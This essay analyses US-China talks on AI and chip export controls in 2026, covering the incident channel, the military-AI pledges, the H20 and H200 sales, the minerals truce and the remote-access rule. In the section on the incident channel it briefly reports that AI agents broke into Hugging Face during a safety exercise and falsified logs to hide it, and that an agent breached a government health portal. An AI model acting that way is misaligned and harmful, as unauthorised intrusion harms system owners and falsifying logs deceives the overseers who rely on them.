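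This is good evidence by the standards used for the chip rules. Soon after a new model had raised the estimated risk, a senior official gave spread to third parties as the reason. The administration had also changed its mind, so the stated reason is less likely to be habitual rhetoric. General rivalry with China cannot explain the timing, because it was just as strong in 2025.

But the protocol Bessent described did not exist yet. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed only that the presidents had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence". In the remarks that TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* quotes, he called for cooperation on "the development and governance of AI" and for AI that serves human progress, but did not mention a protocol or non-state actors.

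Bessent told CNBC that the United States would put its own best practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world", so he also seems not to have had a joint text in mind. A Chinese official who heard that might reasonably have doubted that there was much left to negotiate.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

Officials next discussed AI in person on 20 September, when Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bessent's proposal that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Greer said the discussion did not cover export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment.

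Non-state actors were still on the agenda before the summit that followed. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reports that Bessent said then that the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks, including uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state actors. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions by itself, such as searching a network and running programs on it. Stanciuc cites an earlier Japanese press report that the Americans also wanted AI laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

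The Chinese side said much less. Li called the talks "not bad". The official summary, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), describes candid and constructive exchanges during economic and trade consultations. Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their "first dialogue on AI" under their trade consultation mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva, but the ministry counted New York as the first session of the new series.

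Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments published separate texts, and the passages quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical. Both announce a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, while China's State Council calls it AI. The White House promised the next exchange "by November" and the State Council "in November". The similarity suggests that officials negotiated the wording line by line, so the omissions probably matter. Neither passage mentions non-state actors, model weights or access to models.

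They also left out how the channel would work. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would count, what each side would tell the other, or which agencies would run it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating.

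### What the incident channel would need

Two incidents over the summer had shown how such a channel might be used. In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that this kind of unauthorised access by an agent would be a likely reason to notify the other country.

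Triolo expects each government would first have to require its AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold and assign technical staff to handle the messages. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, suggests limiting the channel to serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

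A deliberate attack could involve a model that a criminal group had stolen or downloaded, so the channel might sometimes carry news that a model had spread. The news would come after the group had the model, but it could still help the other country repair its systems. The channel could do more only if the governments also reported thefts of model weights. A company whose weights had been stolen would be reluctant for its government to tell a rival, because the message would reveal that copies existed and that the company's security had failed.

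Fear that capabilities will spread to the rival limits how useful the channel can be against other kinds of spread. A full account of how an agent escaped would reveal what the model can do and how its developer tested it. Triolo says that how long the channel lasts depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information. But a short message such as "an agent from one of our laboratories is in your hospital network, block these addresses" would be safe to send and probably the most valuable.

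### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also repeated the promise of a direct channel for serious incidents. Neither that article nor Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarises the text that the Treasury released, reports that he mentioned non-state actors.

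Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". This goes further than the Lima understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks.

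China's version was more general. Its official news agency quoted Xi as saying that the countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the foreign ministry's summary named no limits on military systems, and that Washington has not explained what counts as human involvement. It could mean that a commander approves a whole operation once or confirms every strike, which are very different rules for an army with thousands of drones. Neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

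In Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. But the next day, at the White House, he said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". The remarks are compatible if the guardrails are measures each government takes at home.

It is unclear whether officials held the exchange that both governments had promised for November. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that China's commerce ministry announced the first meeting of a new US-China Board of Trade, held by video on 13 November, but it describes no comparable session on AI. Officials may have met alongside the summit without announcing it. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير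 واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

### What became of the aim announced in May?

| Commitment | Who has stated it | Effect on spread to third parties, if both sides kept to it |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear decisions (November 2024) | Both governments | None |
| Protocol to keep models from non-state actors (May 2026) | Bessent | Possibly large, but there is no published text |
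| AI dialogue (September 2026) | Both, in writing | Depends on what they discuss |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | Both, in writing | Warnings after the event |
| Exchange of testing practice (November 2026) | Bessent, as something he expects | Indirect |
| Human involvement in major military actions (November 2026) | Bessent; China speaks only of human control of AI | None |

The only commitment aimed directly at spread has no published text. The closest substitute is the exchange of testing practice. If better tests showed a Chinese laboratory that its new model could plan serious cyberattacks, the laboratory might decide not to publish the weights, or might remove the ability first. Moonshot did something similar when it left cybersecurity data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. But testing doesn't commit a company to act on the results, and Moonshot took its precaution without any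 agreement between governments.

One possible reason the aim faded from the official language is that the summer's incidents changed what officials feared most. In April the danger was that criminals would get hold of Mythos. By September a system had caused an international incident without any criminal's help, and a notification channel suits that kind of event fairly well. If so, the terms still followed the estimated risk, but that risk was no longer mainly one of spread.

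China may also have been unwilling to accept the original aim, though no record of the negotiations shows this. Anthropic and OpenAI already keep their strongest models closed, and the best models that a criminal can download are Chinese. A protocol that kept capable models from non-state actors would therefore require American companies to guard their computers better, but Chinese companies would have to stop publishing their best models, which is how they win users abroad. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, about two weeks before the Shenzhen summit, and nothing in the public commitments would have prevented it.

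Bessent continued to worry about the spread of dangerous models. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that in his interview after Shenzhen he warned of a rapid increase in foreign models, most of them Chinese, and called them "dangerous". He even said that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, which can't be right, given what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. But his remedy had changed. In May he wanted a protocol with China, and in November he said that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

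That change makes the evidence harder to interpret. A government that fears third parties can either negotiate with the rival whose models those parties use or try to keep its own defences ahead of those models. But a government that cared only about beating China would also choose the second policy, so Bessent's November statement is much weaker evidence of his motive than his May statement was.

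### Bessent's lead and Sullivan's trap

Bessent said in May that the two countries could have "wholesome discussions" on AI "because we are in the lead". He doubted they would be having the same discussions if China were that far ahead. Sullivan thinks the Chinese side naturally regards any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

These two statements describe the same situation from opposite sides. If both countries agreed to stop where they are, the one ahead would lose little, but the one behind would be agreeing to stay behind. The Soviet Union raised this objection to the Baruch Plan. If both men are right, the American lead makes the United States more willing to propose limits and China less willing to accept them, and the proposals that survive will be those that don't change the gap. All the commitments of September and November fit that description. An incident channel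 and a promise about military decisions don't limit the work of either country's laboratories.

Bessent's explanation is incomplete at best. The United States was also ahead in May 2024, when the Geneva talks disappointed the American delegation, and in 2025, when the Trump administration showed little interest in talks. A lead may make Washington comfortable with negotiating, but it doesn't explain why negotiations resumed in May 2026. Mythos is a better explanation, because the model demonstrated a specific danger to banks and government networks in both countries.

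Chinese state media and other Chinese commentators reversed Bessent's reading when news of the planned dialogue appeared in July. They argued that Washington wanted to talk because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026), and pointed to the AI partnerships that China had just formed with 28 countries, most of them in the global South. Their argument is hard to reconcile with the measured gap between the two countries' best closed models, but it may be more accurate about influence abroad, where Chinese open models are cheap and anyone can use them.

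Americans also suspect a trap. The Los Angeles Times describes a familiar pattern in which Beijing says it is behind and so gets easier terms. Many in Washington now think China did this when it joined the World Trade Organization and when it negotiated with the Obama administration over hacking. An American negotiator with that history in mind will be slow to offer China anything in return for restraint. Remler advises the Trump administration to base its expectations on American interests.

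The Chinese government's own statements are brief but consistent. It rebuked the United States over its restrictions in 2024. In 2026 it endorsed the dialogue as an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Xi has asked for AI to remain under human control. China usually discusses AI development and governance together, whereas Bessent speaks mostly of risks. China could therefore argue that a country cannot share in governing a technology while another country restricts its development, but Chinese officials did not press that argument in September's published texts.

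### What did China receive?

No public document gives China access to American models or chips, or relief from export controls, in return for restraint in AI. China has not publicly accepted much restraint either. Both countries promised to exchange views and set up a channel. This is closer to coordination than to a trade, since each side does what it would like the other to do and neither makes a concession in return.

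The timing of US chip approvals is weak evidence of a bargain over AI. During the Beijing summit, Reuters reported that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip (AsiaOne). But Bessent, who was negotiating, said that he knew nothing of the approvals and that the Commerce Department made such decisions. The approvals would also have been a poor reward, because Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s as they tried to build their own, although by November it was still the most advanced chip that China could buy with a licence (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

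Trump put off tougher limits on chips before the Shenzhen summit, according to American press reports cited by CNA. When reporters asked about the divisions in his administration, he said that he didn't want to "insult China just before you get there". The delay was a courtesy before a summit with many subjects. In the same week, the Commerce Department released its rule on remote access, which took effect on the day the two presidents met. Trump also suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, provided that better chips existed by then. He attached no condition about AI safety.

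The two governments have traded concessions on goods. They agreed to seek lower tariffs on $30 billion of non-sensitive products in each direction, and China had promised to buy American soybeans and coal. The announcements list these concessions alongside AI, but the tariff cuts are reciprocal, so there is no sign that either government made any of the concessions in exchange for a promise about AI.

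China did gain some standing. Bessent called the two countries "the two AI superpowers", and the September texts give them equal status and a private channel that Britain and Japan do not have. Chinese officials may also learn from a dialogue what worries the Americans. The United States could grant these gains without letting any capability spread.

### Why keep chips out of the AI talks?

Beijing used the Geneva meeting to protest about chips, and the Americans could not get the discussion of safety they had come for. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggested in May that discussing chip exports in separate meetings "may help create a better atmosphere". So discussing chips separately had some support on the Chinese side, at least among academics.

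It also makes technical sense, because chip controls limit what a rival can do with AI but do little about a gang with a downloaded model. An agreement about criminals and runaway agents would have to deal with weights and safeguards instead. The United States in effect handles its two fears separately. It acts alone on its fear of China, through rules with a measurable limit and penalties. It discusses its fear of accidents and third parties with China, and has so far obtained only statements and a plan for a channel.

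Excluding chips and chipmaking equipment from the talks makes further agreement harder, because US restrictions on them are what Beijing has most consistently wanted the United States to reconsider. American negotiators therefore have little to offer if they ask the Chinese government to restrain its laboratories. They can offer information, such as testing methods, but that is unlikely to make up for the customers Chinese companies would lose by promising to stop publishing model weights.

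Even an American negotiator who wanted to offer chips would have trouble doing so. Bessent leads the talks, but the Commerce Department issues the licences. In November, Bessent said publicly that he was frustrated by the department's delays in restricting certain Nvidia chips. Guo Shan, an economist at the firm Hutong Research, told CNA that China sees the infighting and doesn't "really know who they can talk to". She thinks the scandal over diverted Nvidia chips has probably reduced the chance of talks on AI safety.

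Keeping the subjects apart protected the summit. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the November chip rule, yet Xi received Trump two days later and said the countries should manage differences they could not yet resolve. But the protection is only partial, because the AI dialogue belongs to the same consultation mechanism as tariffs and rare earths, and largely the same officials run it. If the trade truce ends in January without a replacement, the incident channel may lose the people who were supposed to set it up.

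## Is it fear of spread, or trade, leverage and the wish to stay ahead?

The trade truce that protects the AI dialogue is partly a deal about export controls. To maintain its supply of Chinese minerals, the United States suspended a rule meant to stop blacklisted Chinese companies from buying American technology through their subsidiaries. Officials may have feared spread less than they said, or their need for the minerals may have outweighed that fear. American decisions could also come from a wish to keep a military and economic lead over China, sell American products, have something to bargain with, or win arguments at home.

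Direct chip sales to China are the hardest case to explain. Within a year, the US government banned one Nvidia chip, allowed it again and then allowed a much better one, though nothing made public in that time suggests the danger had shrunk.

### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers after the rules of October 2023, to stay under the American limits. Its TPP is 2,368, about 15% of an H100's, but its fast memory makes it good at running trained models. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China. Nvidia told investors that the government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for inventory and orders it could no longer use.

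The government reversed the decision in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told reporters that the H20 was part of the deal under which China resumed sales of rare earth magnets, and added that China was getting only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips to China. He said he had asked for 20%. Critics pointed out that the US constitution forbids taxes on exports and that export control law forbids charging a fee for a licence application.

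In December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, this time for a 25% share. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20, and more memory than either. BIS set the conditions in January 2026:

- The chip's TPP had to be below 21,000, which kept out Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.
- The exporter had to show that American customers would not go short.
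- China could receive no more than half as much computing power, in any one product, as American customers had bought.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.
- The buyer had to screen its own customers and could not use the chips for military purposes.

The government collected its 25% as an import tariff when the chips, made in Taiwan, entered the United States for testing, which avoided an open tax on exports.

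These conditions serve different motives. Screening customers limits onward spread. The cap of one half keeps China's purchases below America's but does nothing to prevent diversion. The supply condition protects American buyers, and the 25% share has no security purpose. However, a government that cared mainly about revenue would have approved Blackwell chips too, since they sell for more and Chinese developers want them more.

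China bought few H20s after Washington allowed their sale. About two weeks after the reversal, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to ask whether the chip contained hidden functions for tracking it or shutting it off. Nvidia denied this. American lawmakers had proposed location checks on exported chips to catch smugglers, which gave Beijing a reason, or at least an excuse, to refuse the H20. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter to April.

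The H200 did not sell much better. In mid-November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed H200s to China amid Beijing's import restrictions, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026). The small number of chips China bought legally is therefore a poor measure of how strict the United States was.

American officials have not described the policy consistently. On 13 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump had made it clear that China should get no Nvidia chips "above H100s" (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). A week later he said that China could buy the H200 with a licence. He may have misspoken, and the H100 and H200 have the same total processing performance (TPP).

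Trump gave the clearest hint of his own reasoning in an interview in Shenzhen, when he said that in two or three years he would let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China "because they'll have something else". The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* reports that he also called the H200 old and predicted that Blackwell would be obsolete in another year. On 3 December, EconoTimes' *Trump Says Two Forthcoming Nvidia Chips Will Surpass Blackwell* (2026) reported him saying that China should not have the technology in two coming Nvidia chips. The two remarks are compatible if China may buy older chips while the newest stay in the United States.

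On that reasoning, the distance between the two countries is what matters. A Blackwell chip will do the same work in 2029 as it does now, so the release of a faster Nvidia chip should not reassure anyone worried about what a Chinese laboratory might build with a Blackwell, or publish afterwards. They might be somewhat reassured if better American models had strengthened defences by then, but Trump did not make that argument. His timetable fits the wish to stay ahead much better than it fits fear of onward spread. It also resembles half of Stafford and Trager's proposed agreement, in which the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one. The rival gives up its own research in return, whereas Trump named no condition.

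### Does selling chips keep China dependent?

Lutnick defended the H20 sales in July 2025 by saying that Chinese developers should become addicted to American technology. Programmers have built on CUDA, the software platform for Nvidia's chips, for almost twenty years, and their code needs work before it runs well on a Huawei chip. If Chinese developers can buy Nvidia's second-best product, the argument goes, they won't do that work, and Huawei will lose the customers, income and feedback it needs to improve. The United States can also threaten to stop the sales.

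On this argument, fear of spread is a reason to sell chips. The ability to train strong models and the ability to make powerful chips can both spread to China. Selling chips to China speeds up the first but might slow the second, so an official who worried mostly about a Chinese chip industry could approve H200 sales out of fear of spread.

Opponents of the sales reply that the chips are useful as soon as they arrive, while any benefit from China's dependence on them comes years later, if at all. They also argue that Huawei can sell only as many chips as Chinese factories can make, so as long as it sells them all, an H200 adds to China's computing power without reducing Huawei's sales. Once the factories catch up, Beijing can shut Nvidia out to protect them. They add that the United States had already shown with the H20 that it might stop deliveries without notice, which gives buyers a strong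 reason to find another supplier.

The evidence so far is mixed. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, a project due in 2027, but that other large Chinese companies still depend heavily on CUDA for training. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy American chips suggests it takes the danger of dependence seriously. It also weakens the case for selling the chips, because they can create dependence only if Chinese companies buy them.

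China's minerals show how such dependence gives a supplier power. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, according to US government estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In 2025 its export controls helped push Washington into backing down in the trade war. But using this power even once gives customers a reason to leave, and American officials now urge other countries to find supplies outside China, much as Beijing urges its companies to buy Chinese chips.

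### Minerals for export controls

In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) describes the ban as widely recognised retaliation for new American limits on chip technology and equipment. China added controls on seven rare earth elements in April 2025, during the dispute over tariffs. In May the US government restricted sales of chip design software to China. It lifted those restrictions in July, after China agreed to allow rare earth exports again.

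The next exchange was over a rule aimed directly at onward spread. A company on the Entity List, BIS's blacklist, could avoid the licence requirement by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. In late September 2025, BIS closed that gap with the Affiliates Rule, which covered companies at least half owned by listed ones. China responded in October with broad new controls on rare earths. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month, and in November each government suspended its measure for a year. China also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony.

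Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says that the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for China's suspension of its rare earth restrictions. BIS's own notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), moves the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027, the day the trade truce expires, but gives no policy reason. The rule stays in the regulations, so BIS can bring it back quickly.

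This is the best evidence that Washington will trade away a control on spread. The blacklisted companies had just as many subsidiaries in November 2025 as in September, so the Affiliates Rule still had a clear purpose, but the supply of minerals had changed. Officials may have cared about the rule's purpose even so. The minerals go into American weapons and satellites, and an official might reasonably have thought a shortage more dangerous than a gap in the blacklist.

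Even under the truce, the United States kept the main chip controls of 2022 and 2023 and did not offer Blackwell chips. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a research organisation in Washington, told VOA that China kept its general licensing requirements and its ban on mineral exports for American military use. The suspended measures were all less than a year old, and governments may find new rules easier to trade because few companies and officials have come to rely on them. But age cannot be the whole explanation, since China had announced the military ban together with the gallium ban, which it suspended.

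The truce has held so far. China's commerce ministry said that the November 2026 rule on remote access broke understandings between the two presidents, and threatened countermeasures. But a week later it extended the pause on its minerals ban to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Glaser notes that the extension is short and roughly matches the end of the tariff deal. Beijing can therefore restore the ban soon after the truce ends if the two sides have not agreed on a new one.

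Laws are harder to bargain away than regulations. The AI Overwatch Act, sponsored by a Republican and a Democratic senator, would keep Blackwell chips from China, and its sponsors have brought it into the final negotiations over the annual defence bill. Another bill would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit, a forecasting company, told CNA that Beijing would probably treat the equipment bill as "a pretty big red line". If either bill passes, the president will have less to offer in January, which suits members of Congress who think he offers too much.

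### Why did the rule come in November?

The US government had suspected for two years that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, was helping Chinese buyers get restricted Nvidia chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security began its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Raj's *Why has US put Nvidia-linked Megaspeed on trade blacklist?* reports that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no-sell" list a month later. By then Megaspeed had reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia's chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no court has found that it broke the law.

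Officials in other departments say that Commerce held back. *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that White House and intelligence officials had pressed Lutnick to act since autumn 2025, but that he refused because he feared escalating the trade war with China. They also say that Bessent challenged him about it in the White House on 5 November. The Commerce Department denies that this conversation took place. The sources probably sympathise with Bessent, who has been Lutnick's rival since both wanted to be treasury secretary.

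Parts of their account have better support. Commerce had not added any company to the Entity List for more than a year, according to Curi and Caputo, who checked the official register. Bessent said on television that the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months. BIS (2026), the agency's announcement of the November rule, says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Agencies rarely disclaim their own rules, and WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign of disagreement over whether to issue this one.

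Other allegations are harder to assess. The New York Times reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, abruptly stopped the Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia intervened. Catalini and Rugaber report in *NVIDIA SCANDAL SPARKS TRUMP CABINET SPLIT* that a person familiar with the investigation denied this intervention to the Associated Press. They also report that BIS handed the case to the Justice Department, which may innocently explain why its own work ended.

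Political pressure grew quickly in early November. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Newspapers reported widely on Megaspeed from the following weekend, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November. Democrats demanded that Lutnick preserve his records, while Republican committee chairmen asked Kessler to appear before them. Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick* reports that Lutnick has agreed to testify to a Senate committee on 10 December. BIS released the rule on 16 November, amid predictions of intense congressional oversight, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

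Domestic politics explains when the rule appeared better than it explains what the rule contains. The rule comes with what National Law Review calls a "132-page manual", and it covers data centres, chip designers and factories in detail. That is too much to write in the eight days after the scandal broke, so officials had probably drafted much of it earlier. They also had a reason to, since the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Most likely, officials who feared spread had a rule ready, officials who wanted to protect the truce were holding it up, and the scandal shifted the balance towards the first group.

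On 23 November, Commerce put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List because of the risk of diversion. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the listing would hardly affect Megaspeed's purchases of AI chips because the listing lacks a special designation that covers goods made abroad with American technology. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says that a separate worldwide rule already covers the advanced chips and that BIS will normally refuse Megaspeed a licence. That seems right for the best chips. However, Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its no-sell list 17 months earlier, so the listing probably did more to answer critics than to stop the flow of chips.

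On the same day, Nvidia's board, with Trump's help, reinstated Huang, one of the best-known opponents of strict chip controls. Domestic politics therefore does not always tighten the rules. After his party's midterm losses, Trump also wanted China to buy more from American farmers, and those sales depend on good relations with Beijing.

### What would each explanation predict?

If the United States uses controls mainly for bargaining, we would expect it to suspend them in return for unrelated concessions such as minerals. If it mainly wants revenue, we would expect it to suspend them for money. We would expect a government that fears spread to demand mostly steps that reduce spread, such as better guarding of chips, and one that wants to stay ahead to refuse to trade away its lead. This test can mislead, because officials who sincerely fear spread would still give up a rule in return for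 minerals if they valued the minerals more than preventing the harm.

The treatment of allies is a useful test because most of the explanations give little reason to restrict them. Allies are good customers, and they are neither the opponent in trade talks nor the country that Washington wants to stay ahead of. Domestic lobbying should help American companies most of all. Fear of spread could still justify restricting allies, because secrets can leak from them too, as they did through Klaus Fuchs.

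Fear of spread and the wish to stay ahead both imply some limit on publishing the strongest American model weights, since criminals and Chinese developers could download them. A chip seller should want no such limit, because people who download models need chips to run them. Published weights also provide no leverage in a negotiation, since nobody can withdraw them and offer them again. But the lack of a limit is weak evidence against fear of spread, because American companies already mostly keep their best models closed, and the strongest open models are Chinese.

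The best way to tell these explanations apart is to look at when a government tightens its rules. If it fears spread, we would expect it to act soon after it finds evidence of a leak. If it only wants to stay ahead, we would expect it to act when the leak helped China but not when it helped criminals. If trade talks matter most, we would expect officials to wait until the talks allow it, and if domestic politics matters most, we would expect them to act after publicity or an election.

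| Test | Chip rules | June order on Anthropic's models | US-China talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can something unrelated buy it off? | Yes for the Affiliates Rule and the H200, no for Blackwell. Fits leverage, sales and staying ahead | No, Anthropic gave security commitments. Fits fear of spread | Neither side has traded anything. No clear fit |
| Are friends exempt? | American companies are, Singaporean ones are not. Fits domestic politics and partly fear of spread | No. Fits fear of spread | Allies take no part. No test |
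| Are open weights covered? | No. Fits sales and leverage, but weakly | No. Weak evidence against fear of spread | No. Weak evidence against fear of spread |
| Does it tighten after a leak? | Yes, but more than a year late. Fits domestic politics and leverage | Within three days, after a flaw and not a proven leak. Fits fear of spread or domestic politics | Talks resumed after Mythos Preview, before any known leak. Fits fear of spread |

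No single explanation fits every case. Fear of spread fits the June order best, since that order hurt an American company's sales, angered allies and gave Washington nothing to trade. It fits the H20 and H200 chips worst, because money, minerals and the state of Nvidia's product line determined what China could buy.

### Cases that fit more than one explanation

Lutnick stopped foreigners from using Fable 5 three days after its release, on evidence that Anthropic called narrow and minor. If the reports are right, he resisted acting on Megaspeed for about a year, despite a long investigation and pressure from several departments. If he had been driven by a general fear of spread, he would have acted on both. Blacklisting Megaspeed could have endangered the truce with China, whereas the order against Anthropic mostly upset allies and a company already in dispute with the Pentagon. This suggests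 that officials act on fear of spread when it does not conflict with something they want more.

Sales, dependence and a managed lead explain the H200 approvals about equally well. The approvals are harder to reconcile with the rule on remote access. BIS decides case by case under both policies, so a Chinese company needs American approval to have H200s in China, and a supplier needs it to equip a large data centre in Malaysia that will rent them to that company. Renting is safer, because the operator can cut off the customer and Malaysia could let inspectors in. An official who feared spread above all would favour renting over selling. But the US Treasury earns 25% on a sale and nothing on rental in Malaysia. There is also a security reason for treating sales and rental differently, since data centres abroad can offer Blackwell chips, which no Chinese company may buy.

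BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is evidence of both fear of spread and the wish to stay ahead. It aims to keep companies based in China and other embargoed countries from training advanced models on American chips, which reflects a fear that the rival will catch up. It does so by blocking onward spread through third countries. Both motives call for the same terms in this rule, and any record of the officials' thinking is unlikely to separate them.

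The limit on remote access might still turn out to be a bargaining tool. The truce ends on 10 January, and BIS is accepting comments on the rule until the 19th. If the United States then suspends the limit in return for minerals or farm purchases, it will have traded the rule for concessions, as it did the Affiliates Rule. If it keeps the limit even though China restores its ban on gallium, fear of spread or the wish to stay ahead will be a much better explanation than leverage. But a refusal to trade could also reflect pressure at home, because Democrats will control Congress by then and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects them to push for stricter controls, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

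Possible limits on Chinese open-weight models would need similar care. American policymakers have discussed them on national security grounds since July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, but K3 also nearly matched American models at a much lower price. Singh reports that a source at a Chinese laboratory thinks lawmakers might make it illegal to download and use such models. A ban would protect American developers' sales, but criminals abroad would keep their copies. Nvidia, which profits when American businesses buy hardware to run Chinese models, has signed open letters against such limits. American model developers and hardware sellers therefore have opposite commercial interests, so "selling American products" does not predict a single policy.

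## Could access be traded for restraint in AI?

The United States has let China buy chips for a share of the revenue and has suspended an export rule to get minerals. It has not publicly offered either in return for limits on AI development. Several researchers have proposed such a trade. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which countries could import large numbers of advanced chips only if they regulated their AI developers.

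Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Under their draft agreement, the United States and China would halt all large-scale AI training, including their own.

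*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes national policy more than a treaty. Part of it is about keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors, an aim that rivals could share.

| Proposal | Members receive | Members give up | How others check | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Large imports of the newest chips | Unregulated training of the largest models | An international agency certifies each country's rules, and a registry tracks chips | No large imports until certified |
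| Draft agreement on superintelligence (Scher and colleagues) | Continued use of chips and existing models, and some assurance that nobody else is racing | Large training runs and some research | Inspectors in data centres, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers | No chips or chipmaking equipment, and possible attack if they try to build superintelligence |
| *Superintelligence Strategy*, nonproliferation part | Less danger from rogue actors | Untracked chips and loosely guarded weights | Mainly chip tracking | Rogue actors get neither chips nor weights |

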